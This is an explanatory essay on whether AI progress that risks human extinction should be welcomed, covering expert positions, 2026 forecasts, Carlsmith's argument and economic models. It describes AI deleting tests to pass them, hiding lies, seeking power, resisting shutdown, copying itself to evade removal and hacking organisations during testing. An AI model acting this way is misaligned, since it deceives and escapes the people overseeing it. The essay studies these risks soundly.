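# Whether to welcome AI progress that risks human extinction, and the case for putting prevention first

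## What does the question mean, and why is it urgent now?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing a program. A handful of companies now aim to build AI that does nearly all such work better than any human. Many of the people building it say it could cure diseases and end poverty, but also that it could kill everyone. The debate over AI progress is about how to weigh those prospects, and in practice about how fast the work should go, who may take the risk, and whether preventing disaster should come before everything else.

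### The basic terms

A chess program can beat every living player but do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all of them. A superintelligence would outdo the best chess player, chemist, trial lawyer and military planner, and its owner could run as many copies as their computers allowed. Some people set the bar higher. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) mentions AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

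Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, is misaligned if a programmer asks it to make failing software tests pass and it deletes the tests instead of repairing the program. Doing what a user intends can also conflict with doing good, as when an AI helps a terrorist design a virus that endangers everyone else. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), written for the Associated Press, describes doomsday scenarios involving both kinds of failure, including AI taking control from people and a rogue state or other bad actors using AI.

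Extinction means the death of all humans. A disease that killed most of the world's population would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction if the survivors could rebuild. A famous example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, retold by Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, illustrates how an AI could cause extinction without being given a hostile goal. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The AI converts the entire solar system into computing hardware because more computers help it find a proof.

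Disempowerment leaves humans alive but permanently without control of their future. It doesn't require a coup. Amadori and colleagues describe a gradual route in which AI systems replace people throughout the economy, politics and social life until humans have given up control. People might live like comfortable pensioners but be unable to change a law or shut down a power station, because machines control both and no longer follow human instructions.

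Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Disempowerment counts too, unless the machines in charge happened to run things very well. A small group's permanent world dictatorship, maintained with AI surveillance, would also count, even though the AI would be perfectly obedient. Someone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20 percent may put the chance of extinction far lower, so it matters which of the two a quoted figure refers to.

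### What it means to welcome an advance

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude, the company's AI model. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, the software and mathematics library he had used, certified the proof and congratulated him in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for many years, instead compared the news to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium.

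A person could agree with both reactions, because "welcoming AI progress" has at least three meanings. One is judging the results to be good. A proof of a 167-year-old conjecture is good for number theory however it came about, and someone who accepts the uranium comparison can agree with that.

It can also mean wanting progress to go faster, which is a separate judgment. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and surely sees value in its products, yet he wrote in September 2026 that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (The Express Tribune, *AI risks to humanity revive a long-running debate*, 2026). Conversely, an official who expects little good from AI may still want their country to develop it quickly, for fear that a rival will do so first.

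Celebration, such as congratulations, launch events and cheerful headlines, is public and rewards whoever achieves a result first. A mathematician might be privately delighted by Alpöge's proof and still worry that public applause speeds up a race between companies.

The answer also depends on which kind of AI progress is meant. A person can consistently want faster improvements to a program that only looks for tumors in scans and oppose building superintelligence, just as a person can favor radiotherapy and oppose nuclear weapons. The program's benefit comes from one narrow ability, while the feared danger comes from a system that outdoes people at everything, including achieving its goals against opposition.

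The line is harder to draw for the general-purpose models that companies now sell, because knowledge that helps with a vaccine can also help with a weapon. Veiga reports that Anthropic has put stronger safeguards in its latest models to restrict biological research that could help with weapons. Supporters of speed also reply that the diseases human researchers have failed to cure may need something smarter than human researchers. If they are right, accepting medical AI but refusing superintelligence means giving up some cures, or at least waiting longer for them. Refusing superintelligence would sacrifice much less if narrow tools can find those cures.

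### The main positions

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023, is a well-known advocate of maximum speed. Bostrom, whose book did a lot to spread the fear of superintelligence, argued in 2026 for moving quickly, with a short pause near the end. Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favor pacing, which means slowing capability research without halting it so that safety research can catch up. Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not it is safe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists behind modern AI, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which calls for a ban and sets conditions for lifting it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, sees AI replacing humans as the natural next step.

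| Position | Who holds it | The view in one line |
|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | Marc Andreessen | Any delay costs lives that AI would have saved. |
| Move fast, then pause briefly | Nick Bostrom | Get to the brink of superintelligence quickly, then stop for a short time to make it safer. |
| Pace development | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman | Keep building, but more slowly than possible, so that safeguards can catch up. |
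| Ban superintelligence until developers can show it is safe | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Nobody should build it before scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public backs it. |
| Accept AI as humanity's successor | Richard Sutton | Control will pass to AI, and people should prepare for that instead of resisting it. |

Much of the disagreement among the first four rows comes from different predictions. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines." People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large share of human work and speed up science, without causing human extinction or changing the economy and the balance of power beyond recognition. They therefore have little reason to delay AI progress.

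Believers in the dominance doctrine think superintelligence may be only a few years off and that its operators will be able to control it. They think the first country or company to have it could easily disarm all the others, so their main fear is coming second. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about how soon superintelligence could arrive and how powerful it would be, but they don't believe its operators will keep control of it.

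Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts hedge between these views. Still, much of the disagreement depends on one factual question, whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Someone who wants to win the race could come to favor a ban after changing their mind on that point alone. Sutton's position depends instead on a value judgment, since a person could accept every prediction in the extinction doctrine and still deny that a future without humans in charge would be a loss.

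### Why the question is pressing

The fear is old. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Veiga notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later. For most of the time since, no machine came close enough to taking control for this to be a practical concern.

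On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that urged the world to make preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority," as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Because the statement names a priority but no policy, both people who build the technology and people who now want to ban it could sign it. It shows that leading experts took the risk seriously in 2023, but it gives no argument for how large the risk is and doesn't specify what anyone should give up to reduce it.

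AI has since become far more capable, and it advanced especially fast in mathematics during 2026. In May an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, which were announced in 2000 with a million-dollar prize for each. OpenAI wrote out the whole result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In October the company released 706 significant results at once.

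Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of Lean, followed a month later. Dozens of people compiled it, and several independent programs checked it. Two of those programs have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Mathematicians now have the slower job of working out what its new ideas are.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Williams reports that "superforecasters," people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

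Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Williams suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This view has some merit, because a computer can grade every attempted proof, but no such checker exists for a legal strategy or a peace treaty. Humans may also have been close to the answer anyway, since Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without AI, which other mathematicians are still working through. Even so, AI's proof showed that well-informed people had badly underestimated the speed of progress, at least in mathematics.

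The more worrying possibility is that AI speeds up AI research. Today, the abilities of human researchers limit progress. If AI systems did the research, each improvement would help produce the next, and that limit would disappear. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when this will happen. It became known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of the coming years. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

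Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier. Its main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Earlier in the year, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance of reaching it before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

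Their biggest piece of evidence came from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4 percent under their most aggressive model.

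This relies heavily on an estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The forecasters' other methods do not all agree. A simple extrapolation of the recent rate of progress puts the milestone in July or September 2027, while one based on how much faster AI company staff say they work gives mid-2028. The group published in a hurry, warned of possible errors, and could not settle on why its previous model had been so far off. Its forecasts have moved a lot in three months and could easily move again. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Veiga also cites, found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control.

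Even the low end of the group's range is a 35 percent chance that AI will overtake the top experts within about fourteen months. Treaties usually take longer than that to negotiate. The forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much, but the forecasters themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement or, failing that, a substantial slowdown.

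By then the argument had spread beyond specialists. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10 percent. The post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

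*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Coxon's argument that the companies' safety work is too weak for the pressure it is under, though Coxon did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers who see the danger carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and added that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

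Within days, Amodei said the industry should slow down. According to Veiga, he warned that AI agents acting together could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months unless companies put more time into safeguards. President Trump played down the need to check AI development but accepted that some regulation was necessary. Hiscott and Hendrycks observed in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026) that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown drew still more attention to the subject.

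Researchers had quit over safety before without causing anything like this. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to timing and to the fact that fear attracts attention. The Navier–Stokes result was only days old. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, and Anthropic then revealed that its own models had hacked three organizations during testing. Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that his 10 percent figure is right. Newton also acknowledges the fair suspicion that AI companies talk about doom as marketing, though that explanation fits Coxon poorly because he was leaving the industry.

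On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement Amodei had signed, led a new public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it, according to the Center's own newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering, the most any company has ever raised in one.

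## How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction?

Estimates of the risk from AI range from one in five million to more than three in four, though the people who made them have mostly read the same arguments and seen the same AI systems. No AI has come close to wiping out humanity, so there are no past cases to count, and each estimate depends on how likely someone thinks each step in a chain of future events is.

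### From an unintended goal to the death of everyone

The best-known account of how AI could cause human extinction begins with a failure of training. Developers reward an AI for behavior that scores well rather than writing its goals line by line, and they can't fully see why the resulting system scores well. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of penalizing an AI for lying. The AI may learn not to lie, or it may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect, and its test scores would look the same either way.

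A bad goal matters much more if the AI also seeks power. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, a claim that philosophers call instrumental convergence. The theorem-proving AI in Bostrom's example takes over computers for this reason, and would also have reason to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

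The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to reject the argument at this step. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls arguing that an AI would have to be able to want things before it could want to kill everyone. He now says his old arguments are among the first that people think of and already have well-known replies. The usual reply is that the argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious or hostile. A chess program can take its opponent's queen and win without wanting anything in the human sense.

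Next, people would have to fail to stop it. A lab that catches an AI opening a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world is much harder to remove. To explain why people might not act in time, Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where the chimps design vaccines or plan election campaigns in exchange for food. Even people who distrusted the chimps would find it hard to resist using them during a pandemic, or once a rival had started.

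Smaller failures would probably come first and alarm people, as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did. Carlsmith calls these warning shots and doubts that they would be enough. Developers might fix the behavior they saw and leave the underlying goal in place, and a more capable system would be better at predicting what people would notice. He still thinks correction might well succeed, noting that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power and that people have largely left human cloning alone.

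If it didn't, the AI would still have to gain enough power to defeat everyone. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, thinks this would take just four types of skill. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his argument, lists them as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from humans, and coordinating many agents. Irving adds that AI companies deliberately train for very similar abilities. None of these skills is physical, though, and Carlsmith points out that some technology requires laboratories, workers and experiments, which take time however clever the planner is. An AI could pay people to do that work, or trick or threaten them into it, but any of them might raise the alarm.

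If the argument so far is right, it establishes human disempowerment, but extinction needs a further argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that people live all over the world in very different conditions, and that some could adapt even to a severe disaster. An argument for extinction has to show why nobody would intervene in time, survive or recover. The Black Death gives some idea of how demanding that is. It killed a third of Europe, yet Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, include it among the catastrophes that allow for eventual recovery.

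There are two main arguments for the last step. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that people tend to die as a side effect when AIs that don't care about them use the world's resources for their own ends. Bostrom's theorem-proving AI would kill everyone in this way. Carlsmith argues that humans who threaten an AI's plans, or compete with it for resources, give it a reason to destroy them even if it doesn't hate them. An AI could also look for survivors, which a virus can't do.

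On either argument, an AI takeover could plausibly lead to human extinction but would not guarantee it. Carlsmith notes that training might remove an AI's willingness to harm people directly, even if it still sought power in other ways. An AI in secure control would also have little to fear from the remaining humans, and sparing them might take almost none of its resources. But it would still need some reason to spare them, however slight.

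People could also use AI to cause extinction on purpose, for example by having it design a deadly virus. This wouldn't require the AI to have unintended goals or people to fail to correct them, because the AI would be doing what it was asked. It would still be hard to leave no survivors.

### How Carlsmith reached 5 percent

Carlsmith split the route to disempowerment into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected probabilities for the same premises from 21 superforecasters, according to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their medians are in the last column.

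| Premise | Carlsmith | Chance that all premises so far are true (Carlsmith) | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it. | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it. | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Building a version that won't seek power is much harder than building a dangerous one that still looks attractive to use. | 40% | 21% | 58% |
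| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases that don't quite fit the premises. None of the six premises requires anyone to die, so this is not an estimate of the probability of extinction. If, for illustration, half of such takeovers ended in extinction, the risk of extinction by this route would be about 2.5 percent. His figure also excludes catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause.

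He didn't put much trust in the number himself. Low and high inputs gave him estimates from 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

By May 2022 he had raised his estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent, and he explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had put 65 percent on anyone being able to build such systems by 2070. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8 percent, so these estimates implied 92 percent confidence that humanity would be fine once the systems existed. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8 percent risk would warrant.

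Imagined fear is weak evidence of danger. Carlsmith concedes that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will panic. The division is still a useful check, because multiplying the six steps had made it hard to see how confident he was about the outcome that mattered.

Critics object more generally that multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to give too low an estimate, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to put 99 percent on anything, so each extra premise lowers the estimate. Someone who gives 90 percent to each of six premises ends up at 53 percent, and with ten premises, 35 percent. People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. And the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, for example if someone builds a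 dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

Carlsmith mentions all of these problems in his report. As a check, he cut the argument down to three premises and again got about 5 percent. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement proves little. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He thought even that was probably too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Both men multiplied three numbers, so the method can't explain most of the gap between their estimates. Soares expects dangerous AI sooner than Carlsmith does and thinks it is much harder to make safe.

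In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that Carlsmith should instead have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under that framing, many things must go right for humanity to survive, so the same reluctance to give extreme probabilities raises the estimate of danger.

The superforecasters' answers suggest that the bias is real. They put the chance of all six premises being true at 1 percent, but multiplying their medians for the individual premises gives only about 0.2 percent. Some of that gap may be due to arithmetic, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each forecaster's own product. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* calculates that the same medians imply about a 10 percent chance of a trillion dollars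 of damage from power-seeking AI. The superforecasters found the early premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and mostly disagreed with him about whether people would contain the problem.

### What surveys and panels have found

Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2024. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. When the question specified that this would result from humans failing to control AI, the median was 10 percent. The second estimate should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause the disaster. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording may have strongly affected the answers.

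In another common wording, respondents estimate the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)." Their median answer was also 5 percent, according to The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024). Respondents could count disasters that people survive, so none of these questions measures the risk of extinction alone. The answers also predate the progress of 2025 and 2026.

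The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants about literal extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they rated AI the most likely cause, and suggests this may be because AI can hunt down survivors. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median AI expert 3.9 percent, according to a passage a listener posted to the podcast The Studies Show. Participants read one another's reasons and worked in teams, but their forecasts barely converged.

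A follow-up project brought together people who disagreed even more. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting and video calls between eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and a group of worried experts. The median skeptic initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1 percent, and the median worried expert put it at 25 percent. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried experts 31, but the two groups still disagreed widely at the end.

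In February 2026, leaders and thinkers in AI safety who were invited to a summit on existential security estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. These people chose to work on the danger, which few would do if they considered it negligible.

The superforecasters don't have that bias, and they have good records on questions that resolve within a few years. But they get no feedback to learn from on a question about 2100, and superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in 2026. It's hard to say which group deserves more trust.

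### What individual estimates cover

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay for *Time*, Irving estimates a chance of about 50 percent that everyone will die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI. This is among the highest recent estimates from someone with long experience in the field. He gives no date for the deaths but thinks human actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He says he isn't claiming precision, and that the number reflects how many basic debates remain unresolved.

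Unresolved debates alone don't make a risk 50 percent. Someone who knew nothing could divide the future into extinction, disempowerment and a good outcome, and give each a one-third chance. Irving has other reasons, including the skills that companies train AI for, and his estimate depends on how good those reasons are.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Carlsmith's revised figure is also above 10 percent, but Hubinger's is more pessimistic because it covers about a fifth as many years and a worse outcome. In October, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a one in three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

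Other well-known estimates are harder to compare. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. *The Problem*, an essay arguing that the risk is very high, quotes him giving 10 percent over the next 20 years, and also saying in April 2024 that "the existential threat" was above 50 percent. Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of 25 percent was for things going very badly, which could include many outcomes besides extinction.

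In September, Paul Christiano, a researcher who had long expected AI to advance gradually and end up safe, warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," but he gave no probability. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him saying "Most people could die," a less severe outcome than extinction.

### Why skeptics put the risk much lower

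In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the power-seeking step of the argument. He accepts that the case for catastrophe would follow from a strong enough version of instrumental convergence, but concludes that none of the leading defenses establishes one. Such a version would have to show that AI would seek power so persistently, and on such a scale, that humanity would lose control. Showing that power is useful isn't enough, since money is useful to almost everybody and most people still don't rob banks.

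If Thorstad is right, nobody has shown that capable AI will behave this way. That wouldn't make the chance tiny, because an unproven claim can still be quite likely. Thorstad once put the risk at about one in five million and later said even that was too high. Carlsmith uses the number to show how much confidence such a low figure requires.

A consistent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 10 percent. That possibility alone contributes 2 percent to the average, so their 1 percent estimate is too low. In general, nobody should give more than a 1 in *k* chance to their probability ever becoming *k* times larger. Someone who puts the risk at one in five million therefore has to be at least 99.99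 percent sure that no evidence will ever bring them to 0.2 percent. For people who are nearly certain of extinction, the same limit applies to their probability of survival.

Thorstad can answer this objection, because he also doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all. But someone who refuses to estimate the risk can't also reassure people that it is negligible.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, gave a different reason for skepticism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades as factories and households reorganized around it. They expect organizations to adopt AI at a similar pace, giving people time to keep it in check with familiar tools such as audits, access limits and law. They also argue that an AI's ability gives it little power unless people let it act on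 the world.

This argument is strong for hospitals and banks, which change slowly for good reasons, but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model for AI research the day they finish it. An AI that breaks into computers doesn't have to wait for their owners to adopt it either. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI research also has slow parts, such as experiments that need scarce computers. The speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic is some evidence against those delays mattering much.

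Some critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement on the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. In the magazine *Noema*, Lajoie and Sridhar, two machine learning researchers in Montreal, and their co-authors objected to the focus on extinction.

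*A response to the Richards et al.'s "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk"* argues that work on AI's current harms and work on extinction risk support each other. Understanding why a model produces its outputs would help researchers deal with misinformation today and dangerous goals later. The paper also points out that calling extinction risk a distraction makes sense only if extinction is extremely unlikely, since nobody would say that about a 10 percent chance of everyone dying. So the charge of distraction may be a fair complaint about how journalists and politicians spend their time, but it can't show that the risk is low. If a small group could use AI to rule permanently, the worry about who controls AI is also partly about existential catastrophe.

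### Where the two sides part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, traced the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which often features AI researchers in long interviews. They used several language models to break each opinion into premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disagreed about current facts.

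Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, though both consider extinction unacceptable and they agree on what today's AI can do. They mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually while countermeasures keep up. People would have AI assistants that filter out manipulation the way spam filters catch junk mail, and breakthroughs would spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require extremely complex software to run without errors for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

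Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. Still, the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith on much the same point, whether people could contain a serious failure. Better evidence about that would probably narrow the gap between the estimates more than another debate about values would. But Irving expects these disputes to last until it is too late to change course.

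### What to base a decision on

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody will ever be able to estimate the risk of human extinction this way, because an extinction would leave nobody to record it. The closest substitute is the lifespan of other mammal species, which is very weak evidence about AI because none of them built a machine more intelligent than itself. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone* nevertheless uses it to argue that the risk is minute. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade, and the commenter guesses that the chance for humans is a hundred times lower.

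A decision maker can instead ask how much the right choice depends on the exact probability. Gowers multiplies the number of people alive by the change in probability, and calculates that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, the tournament superforecasters' 0.38 percent amounts to about 31 million expected deaths. Even this figure, the lower of the tournament's two medians, is enough to justify a serious effort at prevention if the effort works, but nobody can measure whether a research project has cut the risk by 0.1 points.

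If the chance of extinction is one in five million, the expected toll is about 1,600 deaths, and many ordinary causes would deserve the money more. To justify ignoring the risk, a government therefore needs to be almost certain that at least one of the steps leading to extinction won't happen. The skeptics' best arguments don't support that much certainty, since they mostly show that a step is unproven or that people might have time to react.

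The exact figure matters much more for choices that require larger sacrifices. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can both support more safety research, but they may well disagree about whether to give up years of medical progress for it.

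## How much extinction risk could greater wealth justify?

Economists can compare money with survival by studying how people trade one for the other, for example when they demand higher pay for dangerous work. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023), a Stanford economist who studies growth, used such evidence to work out how much extinction risk a society should accept in order to get richer. The final version of the paper, Jones (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. The answers range from about 2 percent to more than a third, depending mostly on how much extra money benefits people who are already well off.

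### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines a planner who counts everyone's wellbeing equally and can run advanced AI for *T* years. Each year of AI raises consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services, at a rate *g*, and carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. When the planner switches the AI off, the danger ends and people keep their new standard of living forever. After *T* years:

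consumption per person: c = c₀ × exp(gT)

chance that humanity is still alive: exp(−δT)

Here c₀ is consumption today, and exp is the exponential function, which describes continuous compounding. Utility, u(c), is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, with being dead counted as zero. The planner picks the *T* that maximizes exp(−δT) × u(c). Population size and the discount rate, which gives less weight to later years, only scale the whole expression, so neither affects the choice.

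Suppose the planner considers one more year of AI. The expected loss per person is δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times everything a year of life is worth. The gain is g × c × u′(c), where g × c is the extra consumption and u′(c) is the wellbeing that one more dollar brings. The planner should continue while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

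v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes today's figure from the value of a statistical life, the sum people pay to prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and $10 million is a typical American figure. Dividing it by the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left gives $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

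Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10. A year of life is currently worth only 6, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10.

How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra money loses its value. When risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of income adds the same wellbeing, whether it takes someone from $40,000 to $80,000 or from $4 million to $8 million. With higher risk aversion, each doubling adds less than the one before. In the table, consumption today equals 1.

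| Risk aversion | Value of a year of life | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of AI | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + log c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

In the logarithmic case, log c has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving a 1 percent annual risk for that long is exp(−0.4), or 67 percent. With risk aversion of 2, the value of life rises linearly with consumption, and a 57 percent rise in consumption is enough for it to reach 10.

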